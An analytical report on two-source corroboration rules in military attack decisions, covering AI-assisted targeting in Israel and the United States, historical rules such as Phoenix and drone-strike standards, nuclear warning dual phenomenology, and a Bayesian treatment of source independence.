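# Two-source verification rules for AI-assisted military attack decisions

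## What is a two-source rule, and where does it apply in an attack decision?

A two-source rule requires at least two independent sources to support a target before anyone approves or attacks it. A source is where a piece of information originates, such as a person, an intercepted call, a sensor or a document. Two sources are independent, roughly, when whatever misleads one is unlikely to mislead the other. The people who approve an attack seldom see the target themselves. They act on reports, and many now also rely on AI decision-support systems, software that sorts, merges or scores intelligence and suggests targets to a human who decides.

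One such rule applied to Israel's target bank, a list of targets that analysts prepared before fighting began. Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence division, kept precise coordinates there for people and infrastructure of Hamas and Hezbollah, down to a particular tunnel or apartment floor. Three people familiar with the programme told The Washington Post, for an investigation published fourteen months into the Gaza war, that analysts had to confirm their findings with at least two independent sources and keep the information up to date. Five people told the paper that a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate each target before it entered the bank.

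The rule reaches the public only through these unnamed people, so its wording, including what counted as "independent", remains unknown. The IDF (2024), as the Israel Defense Forces are usually called, has published an account of its targeting procedure that gives no minimum number of sources. (Israel reportedly relaxed a related requirement once the war had begun.)

### The raw material

Human intelligence comes from people, such as informants and prisoners. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and from the emissions of equipment such as radars. Imagery comes from satellites and aircraft, and open-source intelligence comes from public material. The IDF also lists captured enemy documents and ground sensors.

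Each kind of source can mislead for different reasons. An informant may lie for money or repeat a rumour in good faith. A photograph shows only a roof at one moment. Someone can plant a video online. An intercepted caller may be sincere but mistaken, or talking in code. Hamas operatives often used the Arabic word for watermelon to mean a bomb, one person told The Washington Post, and the Israeli software of the time could not distinguish those calls from calls about fruit. This is the practical reason for wanting a second source of a different kind, such as a photograph to check a claim from an informant who may hold a grudge.

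### From first lead to weapon release

An attack decision starts with a lead. An informant names a house, a drone operator sees men unloading crates, or software flags a pattern. The IDF says its Habsora ("the Gospel") system combines many datasets and suggests physical objects that may be linked to an armed group. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, CNN's Lyngaas reports, citing multiple sources, that AI tools sifted satellite and signals data in the 2026 Iran war and flagged potential targets for American commanders. No one needs two sources to start investigating a lead, and the evidence for it can be weak as long as everyone still treats it as a lead.

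An analyst then tries to turn it into a target. A two-source rule fits naturally at this stage because the analyst still has time to request a satellite pass, search old intercepts or have someone question the informant again. The Israeli rule applied here. Software does much of the merging of data. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists data fusion and the spotting, classifying and tracking of objects and people among the jobs that AI tools perform in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform. The IDF requires its analysts to examine the basis of a Habsora suggestion independently, in light of the sources behind it and of additional ones "to the extent additional sources are relevant". As published, this requirement does not by itself oblige the analyst to find a second origin.

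Others then review the analyst's target. In Israel, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. NATO's *AJP-3.9*, the alliance's doctrine for joint targeting, calls for quality control of the intelligence at least one command level above the task force that will fight. The United States has an outside check called vetting, in which intelligence agencies beyond the command assess the file, but a commander may proceed without it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016), a standard for developing targets, recommended vetting for riskier cases, such as targets in cities, and described it as a way to share some of the risk with those agencies. The Joint Chiefs' *JP 3-60* (2018) nearly contradicted that description, stating that vetting clarifies the uncertainty about a target and does not "reduce or share in the risk of a strike". Under both documents, a reviewer can ask for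 another source, but the reviewer's reply does not bind the commander.

Validation is the formal test of whether the target fits the commander's aims, the law and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that limit when a force may fire. NATO assigns this test to a board with operations, intelligence and legal staff. The board must consider "the accuracy and credibility of sources", though the definition sets no minimum number of sources. The American definition in JP 3-60 covers guidance, law and rules of engagement but not sources, so on paper the quality of the evidence is judged in the earlier stages. Legal advisers take part in both systems. NATO expects them to make specific requests for intelligence, so they too can insist on corroboration, which is support for a specific claim from a source other than the one that first made it.

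Planners match a weapon to the target and estimate the harm to nearby civilians, both of which RUSI lists as AI-assisted tasks, and a commander decides whether to attack. The commander can refuse a target that rests on one report, but only if the file shows the sources. A former senior official told The Washington Post that Unit 8200's reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether a finding came from human analysts or from an AI system. Commanders who read the summary could not tell which it was, although an analyst could click through to the underlying information.

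The last check comes between approval of the attack and release of the weapon. US doctrine calls for positive identification, meaning the required certainty that what is in view is a lawful target, when a crew or sensor operator fixes the target's position. It then calls for identification again before the attack and throughout it. NATO tells forces to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military. A new look from the air can therefore serve as a late second source, although mostly for where the target is and whether it has moved.

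### Planned and short-notice attacks

That sequence describes deliberate targeting, in which a force plans attacks in advance from a list. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear, or that the force finally locates, during current operations, which for NATO usually means the current 24 hours. The distinction is about time, and the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones. A planned target can also go through the short-notice procedure on the day of the attack to confirm the earlier decision.

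American forces shorten a dynamic attack to six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that the same general standards of diligence apply, but accept that analysts may describe such a target in less detail before the attack. They also say that one aircraft with both sensors and weapons may carry out all six steps, with a much shorter approval process. The aircraft that finds the target then also confirms it, and the crew has a second source only if someone elsewhere has one and can send it in time. The detailed procedures for crews and staffs are hard to establish from outside, because the manual that the American services share, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution.

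A short-notice target may have too little intelligence on file, but deliberate targets are also risky because all the intelligence on a banked target, however plentiful, may be two years old. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) describes Israeli databases that use AI to help track and update thousands of banked targets. At that scale, the second half of the Israeli rule, the duty to keep refreshing the intelligence, probably takes as much labour as the first.

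### A target file contains several claims

A target file contains at least five claims: what the object is, where it is, who uses it and for what, whether all this is still true, and whether civilians are present. People who call a target "confirmed" by two sources treat these as a single claim. Doctrine already separates some of them. NATO divides positive identification into function and location. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have vetters separately verify a target's description, location, function and significance, and the effect that planners expect from hitting it.

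In a hypothetical case, an informant reports that an armed group keeps rockets in a warehouse on the mill road outside a town. An analyst then finds a satellite picture of the road that shows the warehouse.

| Claim in the file | Informant | Satellite picture |
|---|---|---|
| What the object is | A warehouse | A long building with loading bays |
| Where it is | On the mill road, past the bridge | Exact coordinates |
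| Who uses it, and for what | An armed group, for storing rockets | Lorries in the yard, as at any warehouse |
| Whether this is still true | He was last inside six weeks ago | The building was standing nine days ago |
| Whether civilians are present | He did not mention any | Nobody outdoors at the moment of the picture |

This target has two sources, an informant and a picture. Both support what the building is and where it stands, but only the informant reports the rockets, which are the only thing that would make it a lawful target. The picture would look exactly the same if the informant had invented them. The agreement on location is also a little dangerous, because it makes the informant seem reliable when any local resident would have known where the building is.

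An intercepted call in which a fighter arranges to collect rockets from the mill road would count as another source, unless the caller had only heard the story from the informant. Such evidence is harder to get than a photograph. According to the US Air Force, analysts can see or sense what a target is, but they usually have to infer what it does because they cannot observe it directly. If a two-source rule does not specify which claim needs two sources, analysts will therefore tend to look for the second source for whichever claim is easiest to support.

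The last row of the table is the weakest, and staffs generally handle it separately, as an estimate of collateral damage. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that searches a circle around a proposed target for civilian buildings. The user chooses the radius and the datasets, which always include the global no-strike list of protected sites. That list can be out of date, and Palantir sees a case for adding phone locations and recent photographs. An empty result would mean only that no dataset lists a school or a hospital within the circle, and a caretaker's family could still be living in the back room of the warehouse.

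### Sources, sensors, reviewers and approvals

When a spokesman says that a target was double-checked, he may mean any of four things, and they catch different errors.

Two sources are two origins of information. They protect against an origin that is wrong or lying, which for the warehouse means the informant.

A second sensor helps confirm some claims but not others. Suppose a drone films the warehouse with a daylight camera and an infrared one. If both show a lorry in the yard, glare or a faulty lens is no longer a plausible explanation, so the second camera adds some support for the claim that a lorry is there. But both cameras are on one aircraft and take their position from the same navigation system, so an error in that system would place both pictures on the wrong road. Pointing more cameras at the roof also would not add a source for the claim that there are rockets beneath it.

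Two reviewers who read the same evidence catch errors in reasoning and transcription, such as a misread coordinate or a "possible" that became a "probable" in the summary. But if two officers read the informant's report and both find it convincing, they still have only one source. American vetting is mostly this kind of review of the same evidence, unless one of the agencies contributes its own information.

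Requiring two approvals means that two people must consent to the attack. The lawyer who validates the warehouse judges whether a building with rockets in it is a lawful target, but has no independent knowledge of the rockets. The Israeli procedure, as The Washington Post's sources described it, properly separated finding sources from giving approval. The analyst found two sources, and then an officer and a lawyer approved the attack. The danger is that people will substitute approvals for sources, since signatures are much quicker to obtain and a form with four of them looks thoroughly checked.

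### What the rule prevents, and what it costs

A two-source rule is meant to prevent an attack based on a single report that is mistaken or planted. Two independent reports are less likely to share an error than one report is to contain it, though how much less depends on how independent they are. The rule does not protect against an error that both sources share, and it does not address whether an attack on a correctly identified target would kill too many bystanders.

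Following a two-source rule takes labour and time. Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that analysts could add about 50 new targets in Gaza to the target bank per year before Habsora, and that Habsora generated 100 a day. Those figures compare whole methods of work, so they don't show how much of the earlier delay came from finding a second source. Yossi Sariel, who later commanded Unit 8200, wrote that AI would remove a "human bottleneck", and corroboration was part of the work those humans did.

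Strict rules can also let a target escape. David Deptula, a retired American general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that restrictive rules made US forces pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and he asked how many people had died as a result. He also recalled planners telling him in 2015 that a target in Syria could take over 45 days to approve. Both are fair examples of the drawbacks of caution, but neither shows the effect of a two-source rule. Deptula blames the Afghan case on a requirement that a four-star general approve every bomb, and the Syrian case on a demand for certainty that no civilian would be harmed. An army that wanted to move faster could have shortened the chain of approvals and still required a second source.

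The pressure to move faster has grown since then. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, declared under oath that US forces had used AI to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets in Iran within 96 hours, Task & Purpose reports. That is about one target every three minutes. Checking each target may have taken longer, because a force can build its target files months before a war. If so, the checking left for those four days was largely to see whether old files were still accurate.

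## Which armed forces have required corroboration, and how do their rules define it?

Most of the corroboration rules whose wording has become public come from American forces or from programmes that the United States supported. Four are specific enough to compare. They governed the arrest of suspected communist organisers in South Vietnam, a list of Afghan drug traffickers whom troops could kill, drone strikes in Yemen and Somalia, and the warning system for a nuclear attack on the United States. (NATO's command in Afghanistan also banned some attacks that rested on a single source.)

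| Rule | Claim that needed support | What counted as support | Test of independence | Known way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, South Vietnam | The suspect belonged to the Viet Cong's political organisation | Three intelligence reports | Different reporting agencies | A warrant could follow the arrest |
| Afghan traffickers, 2009 | The trafficker had links to the insurgency | Two human sources and "substantial additional evidence" | None made public | None made public |
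| Yemen and Somalia, 2011–12 | The target was present | Two forms of intelligence, and none that contradicted them | Different "forms", with no public definition | None made public |
| US nuclear warning | Missiles are on their way | Detection by satellite and by radar | Different physical effects | No public rule binds the president to wait |

### Three reports from different agencies

Phoenix was a South Vietnamese programme with American advisers and money. It tried to break up the civilian leadership of the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, by capturing its members, persuading them to defect or killing them. The CIA's *Everything Senators Might Want to Know About Phoenix* (1973) states that an official, usually the province chief, needed at least three reports "from different reporting agencies" before signing an arrest order.

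The highest number in the table therefore applied to arrests of suspects who carried valid identity cards and lived among the population. Other members lived in defended jungle bases, where the army pursued them in ordinary military operations. The CIA mentions no minimum number of reports for these operations, and says that most of the people killed under the programme died in them.

Reports from different agencies can also come from the same source. Several South Vietnamese police, military and civilian services collected intelligence on the Viet Cong, and some informants were paid according to the value of their information. In principle, an informant with a grudge could have sold the same name to three offices, producing three reports. Phoenix may have made such duplication more likely, because it brought the agencies' representatives together in district centres to pool what they knew.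 Pooling is a sensible way to find people, but it also makes it easier for one agency's rumour to enter another agency's files.

South Vietnamese law allowed an official to "correct" an arrest made without a warrant by issuing the warrant afterwards. The CIA did not explain whether, in such cases, the three reports the rule required had to exist before the arrest. The government also set quotas for districts and provinces, which gave officials a reason to accept a weak third report.

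It is hard to tell how often anyone followed the rule. The CIA prepared its package for William Colby, who had overseen American support for Phoenix and was about to face a confirmation hearing, and built the text from his earlier statements. The package is therefore good evidence of the official rule but poor evidence of practice. American and South Vietnamese staff rejected 30 to 40 per cent of the reported captures, defections and deaths in 1968 for lack of evidence, so some checking took place, though only after the event. RAND's *The Phoenix Program and Contemporary Counterinsurgency* places the truth about the programme somewhere between the most extreme claims.

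### Two informants and something more

In 2009 two American generals told staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that forces in Afghanistan could kill drug traffickers with proven links to the insurgency. They said the military needed two verifiable human sources and substantial additional evidence to put a trafficker on the target list. The list then had 367 people whom troops could kill or capture, including about 50 traffickers. The rules of engagement were classified, so the public has only the generals' description of the standard.

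Two human sources are an odd minimum for this claim, because two sincere people can both believe the same false rumour. The committee's staff noted that in Afghanistan it was easy to accuse someone of drug dealing and hard to prove or disprove the charge. A senior American diplomat had told President Hamid Karzai that one of his brothers was involved in drugs. When Karzai asked for hard evidence, the diplomat conceded that he had only "rumor and circumstantial evidence". The brother denied the accusations.

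"Verifiable" might exclude them, depending on what it meant. It could mean that an officer could confirm who the informant was and whether he had access to the trafficker, or that someone could check the story itself, which is a much stronger test. The additional evidence probably mattered more than the second informant. Afghan police had begun to monitor mobile phones in December 2008, and an intercepted call about a payment to the Taliban would have been stronger evidence of the trafficker's link to the insurgency than another accusation. But the generals did not specify what kind of evidence was needed, or whether it had to concern the insurgency rather than the drugs.

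### Two forms, and nothing against

A 2013 Pentagon study obtained by The Intercept covers strikes in Yemen and Somalia by the Joint Special Operations Command, which runs the US military's most secret raids. According to the study, a strike required "near certainty" that the target was present, "based on two forms of intelligence", with "no contradictory intelligence".

The two forms of intelligence were meant only to establish that the man was there at the time. Officials had already decided who he was and whether the military could kill him. That decision went up a long chain to the president, whose approval gave the command 60 days to strike. As The Intercept describes the study, it gives no minimum for the earlier and arguably harder question of what the man had done.

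A "form" is presumably a kind of intelligence, such as signals or imagery, but the published wording is unclear. Suppose an intercepted call contains the target's name and the phone's signal places it in a particular car. If each counts as a form, both forms come from the same phone, and a cousin who borrowed it could be killed. Drone video of the car would be a different kind of intelligence, but the crew might still know only that whoever has the phone is in the car. This danger was real in these campaigns, which relied heavily on signals intelligence, much of it from foreign governments that may have had their own agendas. The study called accurate positive identification a "critical" issue.

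The clause about contradictory intelligence improves on a simple count. Two reports in favour and one against would satisfy a plain two-source rule, but under this clause the third report should stop the strike. This works only if somebody looks for contrary evidence and recognises it. The White House published guidelines in May 2013 that also required near certainty that the target was present but, as quoted by The Intercept, did not specify how many forms of intelligence were needed. The National Security Council would not explain why the two standards differed.

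### Nuclear warning and dual phenomenology

American nuclear warning has the most exact definition of independence. "Dual phenomenology" means that two kinds of sensor detect the same attack by different physical effects. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* refers to "two independent information sources". The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) divides strategic warning into the same two parts, satellites and ground-based radars.

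The satellites detect heat from a ballistic missile's engines, which burn for the first few minutes of flight. The exhaust is bright enough in infrared light for a sensor to detect it from about 22,000 miles up. *Missile Warning*, an older description of the American system, explains that Defense Support Program satellites were normally the first to detect a launch. They also detected the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War. Once the engines stop, the plume disappears, and operators have to estimate the rest of the missile's path from what the satellite recorded.

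The radars send out radio waves and measure the echo from the object itself, so they can follow a missile or warhead after its engines have stopped. But a radar can't detect the object until it rises above the radar's horizon. For a missile from another continent, that can take ten minutes or more of a flight of about thirty. The United States built its PAVE PAWS warning radars in the late 1970s and early 1980s to detect a Soviet attack and, according to CSIS's *Sensors and Command and Control*, has since upgraded them to track missiles for missile defence. Operators can compare the radar track with the satellite's record of the launch time, launch place and missile's direction. If the two match, it is very hard to explain them by anything except a missile.

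The different physics matters because most things that cause a false alarm in one kind of sensor don't affect the other. In 1960 echoes from the rising moon set off an alarm at a new American warning radar in Greenland, but the moon has no rocket exhaust for an infrared sensor to detect. In 1983 sunlight on high clouds set off a Soviet satellite alarm, and a radar would have found no missiles. A second satellite gives much weaker protection. A Nautilus Institute analysis of an instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, describes reliance on "stereo" coverage, in which more than one satellite observes the same infrared signature. This gives a better position and track, but both satellites still detect heat, much like the two cameras on one drone above the warehouse.

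According to the Nautilus Institute, Strategic Command uses dual phenomenology, which means confirmation by two different kinds of sensor, to set the threat level of a possible missile detected by satellite. The rule therefore governs how seriously officers treat a warning, but it does not physically or legally prevent a launch. No public American rule forbids a president from acting on a warning from only one kind of sensor.

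### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, and at other American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers then checked with the satellite and radar sites, none of which had detected an attack. The false warning came from training scenario data that had entered the live warning computer.

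Seven months later, on 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed two incoming missiles and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. The numbers kept changing in ways that made no sense, the displays at different command centres did not match, and the sensors again detected no missiles. The same fault returned on 6 June. Engineers traced it to a failed chip in communications equipment, which put the digit 2 into messages where the number of missiles should have been zero.

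All three alarms came from faults in machines that handled the satellite and radar data, rather than in the sensors themselves. In 1979, several command centres agreed because they all depended on the same computer, but an officer might reasonably have taken their agreement as confirmation. The 1979 alarm was a common-cause error, in which one fault makes several apparent sources wrong at once.

Dual phenomenology still helped, because staff could bypass the faulty equipment and ask the sites directly. Using sensors with different physics protects against a fault in what they measure, but a fault in shared processing can still put false satellite and radar data on the same screen. The separate telephone lines to the sites therefore mattered as much as the sensors' different physics, which suggests that the definition should also require separate communication paths. NORAD later moved its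 software testing to a separate facility and added checks for errors in messages.

When a second sensor, such as a radar, detects nothing, that is evidence against an attack only if the sensor works and covers the right part of the sky. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) found that Russia had only one working early-warning satellite in geostationary orbit, launched in 1992, and large holes in its radar coverage. Russian officers could not use such a system to reassure themselves that no attack was under way. Requiring two detections before anyone raises the alarm would then be dangerous, because a real attack might trigger only one, while accepting a single detection would bring back the false alarms. The country has to repair its sensors, because no wording of the rule avoids both problems.

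China may face a newer version of the processing problem. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes Chinese interest in fusing data from different types of sensors, and optimism that AI can distinguish real alarms from false ones. It argues that both undermine potential dual phenomenology practices. If one program merges heat and radar data before anyone sees them, the officer receives a single result, which a fault in that program can corrupt entirely. Fusion need not have this effect if the officer can still view each sensor's data separately, as the Americans did in 1979.

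Even a perfect match between satellite and radar tells a president only that missiles are coming. War on the Rocks points out that a track does not show whether a missile carries a nuclear warhead, which becomes clear only at the end of its flight. American satellites can also detect nuclear explosions, but only when it is too late to prevent the first one.

### Certainty instead of a number

The doctrine for ordinary attacks is far less precise about sources. American doctrine is written in terms of certainty. US soldiers who invaded Iraq in 2003 carried a card that defined positive identification as reasonable certainty that the proposed target was a legitimate military target. Soldiers who lacked that certainty were to ask the next higher commander. Neither that definition nor the Joint Chiefs' definition of validation sets a number of sources. Voss (2025) notes in *The overlooked importance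 of intelligence analysis in IHL* that the release of some newer editions of American doctrine is limited, so a number could exist in a text that outsiders cannot read, or in the orders for a particular operation. The study on Yemen and Somalia is an example of this.

There is a decent case for requiring certainty rather than a set number of sources. A crew that watches a launcher fire a rocket needs no informant to confirm that it is a launcher, and two weak reports can leave a sensible commander unconvinced. Analysts also seek corroboration when no rule requires it. Voss, an intelligence officer in the US Air Force Reserve, gives the example of an analyst who sees a blurry image and requests electronic intelligence from the same coordinates. If a military radar is transmitting there, its signal can identify what the picture could not. This applies dual phenomenology on a small scale, but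 without a rule it depends on someone deciding to make the request.

The Pentagon acknowledged in 2022 that its operations and intelligence staffs used different standards for terms of certainty, and called for common ones. Voss points out that American intelligence agencies use "likely" for probabilities as low as 55 per cent. A commander who hears that a building is "likely" a weapons store may not realise that the analyst could mean only slightly better than even odds. A two-source requirement is a cruder test than a stated level of certainty, but someone can check afterwards whether the file contained two sources.

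NATO comes a little closer to a rule about sources, because its validation board must weigh their quality, but its definition of validation sets no minimum number either. The same applies to Britain, which uses NATO's joint targeting doctrine as its own. Voss also cites the British manual on the law of armed conflict, and those of several other countries, for the principle that a commander must obtain the best possible intelligence. This requires the commander to make an effort, but one good source could be enough if no other was available.

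### How intelligence services grade a report

Corroboration has a formal role earlier in the process, when an intelligence officer grades a report. NATO grades the source with a letter and the information with a number.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
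| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The source and the report are graded separately because a source's reliability doesn't determine whether a particular report is true. An informant with no record gets an F, which means "unknown" and is not the worst grade. If his report matches what the service knows from other sources, it can be graded F1.

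Under NATO's notes to an early-2000s edition of the scale, information earns the top rating, 1, if it certainly comes from a different source than what the service already holds on the subject. It gets a 2 if nobody can guarantee that the sources are independent but earlier reports make the information likely. Outside nuclear warning, none of these texts comes closer to defining independence. Comparing origins is a better test than comparing agencies, but it doesn't address whether two different origins might share an assumption or pass through the same faulty database.

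The grade is also easy to misuse. An officer who grades each statement about the warehouse separately would give a 1 to its location, which the satellite picture confirms, and perhaps a 3 to the claim about the rockets. If he gives the whole report one grade, the confirmed location can raise the grade of the rocket claim too, and a later reader will see only "confirmed by other sources".

American intelligence agencies rely more on describing their sources. Their directive on analytic standards, which Voss sets out in full, requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources in every product, explain uncertainties, and separate the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions. A companion directive covers how analysts cite sources. Readers should therefore be able to see when a judgement rests on one informant, but the standards do not prevent an analyst from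 making such a judgement. In late 2022 Congress required the agencies to hold yearly training in the standards for five years. Voss presumes it did so because analysts were not applying them well enough.

Descriptions and grades are supposed to preserve doubt as a report moves towards a decision, but people find that difficult. Voss draws on Richards Heuer, who wrote a classic book on the psychology of intelligence analysis, to describe the "best guess" strategy, in which analysts tend to either fully accept or fully reject evidence of uncertain accuracy. A two-source rule can encourage the same habit, because two reports that each deserve a grade of 3 become "two sources", and the count doesn't show the doubt about either one.

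### What the texts leave undefined

Among these rules and standards, only those for nuclear warning specify how far back an analyst must trace a report before calling it a separate source. No published wording limits the time between two sources. If an informant saw rockets in March and an intercept mentioned the same rockets in September, the two might corroborate each other, or they might show that the situation had changed.

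The power to waive a rule is just as unclear. According to the Yemen study, a strike had to stop if the American ambassador or another required official disagreed with it, but this veto does not show whether anyone could accept one form of intelligence instead of two when the 60 days were running out.

It is also unclear whether a failure to see something counts as a source. Before a 2019 air strike at Baghuz, Syria, allied Syrian fighters gave assurances that there were no civilians in the area, American special forces on the ground reported seeing none, and drone operators could not make out any on video. If failing to see civilians counts, the strike had three sources for their absence. Voss reports that estimates of civilian deaths range from 4 to 64. A four-star general who reviewed the strike concluded that the ground commander had, through no fault of his own, relied on data that was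 "not fully accurate".

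## What makes two sources independent?

Two sources are independent about a claim if, whether the claim is true or false, a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely. The assurances at Baghuz were probably not independent. Neither the soldiers on the ground nor the drone's camera could have seen anyone under cover, so both could have missed the same people.

Statisticians call this property conditional independence because they compare errors with the truth held fixed. Without that condition, any two good sources would look dependent. Two accurate thermometers in a room rise and fall together because both follow the temperature, although neither affects the other. Frequent agreement therefore does not show whether one source copies another.

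An informant says there are rockets in the warehouse on the mill road, and an intercepted caller mentions them too. The two sources are not independent if the informant being wrong would make the caller more likely to be wrong as well. This would happen if both had heard the same rumour in the market, but not if the caller was a driver who delivered to the building and had never heard the rumour.

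### What a second report adds

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, shows how far a new report should change someone's estimate. *Theorem for Prediction*, a CIA article on using the rule in intelligence work, expresses it in terms of odds:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the report arrives. Odds of 1 to 19 are a probability of 5 per cent. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often such a report appears when the claim is true than when it is false. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, applied the same rule to strategic warning, where the rival hypotheses are that an attack is imminent and that it is not.

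In an invented example, 5 per cent of the places an army examines are valid targets, and each source gives a positive report for 90 per cent of the valid places and 10 per cent of the others. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 10, or 9. One positive report raises the odds that a place is a valid target from 1:19 to 9:19, a probability of about 32 per cent. A second, independent positive report multiplies the odds by 9 again, to 81:19, a probability of 81 per cent.

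The same result can be shown with counts for 2,000 places, of which 100 are valid targets. The first source reports 90 of these, along with 190 of the 1,900 invalid places. Most of its positive reports are wrong because there are so many more invalid places than valid ones. The second source confirms 81 of the 90 and only 19 of the 190. Requiring both sources greatly reduces mistaken attacks but raises the number of missed valid targets from 10 to 19.

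Even so, almost one in five of the places with two independent positive reports is not a valid target. If only 1 per cent of the places were valid to begin with, a place with two positive reports would have a 45 per cent probability of being valid. A two-source rule therefore does not correspond to a fixed level of certainty. An army that has attacked the obvious targets and moves on to less obvious ones will make more mistakes under the same rule, even if its sources are as good as before.

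### When the second source copies the first

A source that only repeats another adds no evidence. *Theorem for Prediction* describes an experiment in which students judged the odds after successive draws of poker chips. Each new draw gave them more evidence, but showing them the first chip again would have given them none.

Real sources may do some of each. Let *c* be the share of cases in which the second source merely repeats the first, and suppose that it is independent in the rest. Once the first source has given a positive report, the likelihood ratio of a positive report from the second is:

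*L* = [*c* + 0.9(1 − *c*)] ÷ [*c* + 0.1(1 − *c*)]

The top line is the chance of a second positive report if the place is a valid target, and the bottom line is the chance if it is not. When the second source copies half the time, the ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.55, or about 1.7. A second positive report then raises the odds that the place is a valid target from 9:19 to only about 16:19, a probability of 45 per cent.

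| Share of cases copied | Likelihood ratio of the second report | Probability that the target is valid | Invalid places that pass, out of 1,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 81% | 19 |
| 10% | 4.8 | 69% | 36 |
| 25% | 2.8 | 57% | 62 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 45% | 105 |
| All | 1.0 | 32% | 190 |

Two sources that are mostly independent give much weaker assurance than they seem to. If the second source copies the first in only one case in ten, the number of invalid places that pass nearly doubles, while the number of valid ones that pass rises from 81 to 82.

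Copying also makes the system look more productive. Two independent sources confirm 100 of the 2,000 places, but a second source that always copies confirms 280. An officer who judged analysts by the number of targets they confirmed would prefer the source that copies, even though it adds no evidence.

### Searching until something agrees

An analyst can also undermine a two-source rule with independent sources by trying one check after another until one supports the target. Suppose he has ten possible checks, each with a 10 per cent chance of wrongly supporting an invalid target. The chance that none supports it is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so about 65 per cent of invalid targets would pass.

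About 124 of the 190 invalid places that the first source reported would get a second source in this way, as would nearly all of the 90 valid ones. A confirmed target would therefore have about a 42 per cent chance of being valid. Its file would show two independent sources, just as it would if the chance were 81 per cent.

The missing information is in the failed checks. In this example a negative report has a likelihood ratio of one-ninth, so it exactly cancels a positive one. If the analyst's first check fails and the second succeeds, the probability is still 32 per cent. After two failures and a success it is back to 5 per cent, where it stood before anyone had reported anything. (A week without a relevant phone call is usually weaker evidence than this, since people may not mention a real rocket store for a week either.)

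The analyst should therefore name the second source before consulting it, and keep the result on file whatever it is. He can still use a better source that turns up later. He can make as many checks as he likes, as long as the person who approves the target can see all of them.

American analysts made a related mistake about Iraq in 2002. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), from an official inquiry into American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, describes how they counted tanker lorries at Iraqi ammunition depots. Iraq had used this type of lorry to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. From March 2002 the analysts noticed more of them in satellite pictures and concluded that Iraq had started making chemical weapons again.

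But in the same month the United States had begun to photograph many more sites. Its imagery collection on suspected Iraqi weapons programmes more than doubled between 2001 and 2002, and some depots had no regular series of earlier pictures to compare with the new ones. The analysts may have seen more lorries at least partly because there were more photographs. They did not know how much the collection had changed, so they could not allow for it.

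### How sources come to share an error

Sources can lose their independence in at least six ways. The warehouse could suffer from all of them.

| What the sources share | How it could happen at the warehouse | What an analyst would need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The intercepted caller heard about the rockets from the informant | Who told each source |
| Collection channel | Two informants speak through one interpreter, who embellishes both stories | Who handled and translated each report |
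| Processing | Two reports mention "the mill", and one database places both at the wrong building | Which software and databases the reports passed through |
| Background assumption | Two analysts take it for granted that any lorry on that road at night belongs to the armed group | What each would conclude without the assumption |
| Enemy deception | The group parks a dummy launcher in the yard and discusses it on the radio | Whether the enemy expects both kinds of surveillance |
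| Knowledge of the first answer | A colleague tells the second analyst that the picture shows a rocket store before she looks at it | What she knew when she reached her conclusion |

A shared origin leads to circular reporting, in which one original report returns by several routes and analysts count it as several. This can happen without anyone lying. For example, agency A passes a report to agency B, which includes it in a summary but omits the informant's name to protect him. Agency A then receives the summary and takes it as confirmation of its own view. Omitting the name makes the report harder to trace. A permanent code for each informant would help, because readers could recognise the same person in two reports without knowing who he was.

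Shared processing is harder to notice because the original sources may be excellent. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal found that none of the databases used to verify the target had the embassy's correct location. Checking a second database was no protection when both had the same gap. (AI models that learned from the same data may share errors for a similar reason.)

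Sensors that work in different ways, as in nuclear warning, protect well against accidents, because clouds or moonlight that fool one sensor are unlikely to fool another in the same way. They protect less well against deception, because an enemy who knows that the other side has both drones and radio intercepts can stage a false scene and a false conversation to match it. According to the WMD Commission, Iraq tried to flood American human intelligence with misleading information, and the Americans knew about it by the early 1990s.

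The second analyst in the last row checks how her colleague read the picture, but she is more likely to reach the same conclusion if she already knows his. This is easy to fix by giving her the picture alone and having her write down her conclusion before she reads his.

### The sources on Iraq's weapons

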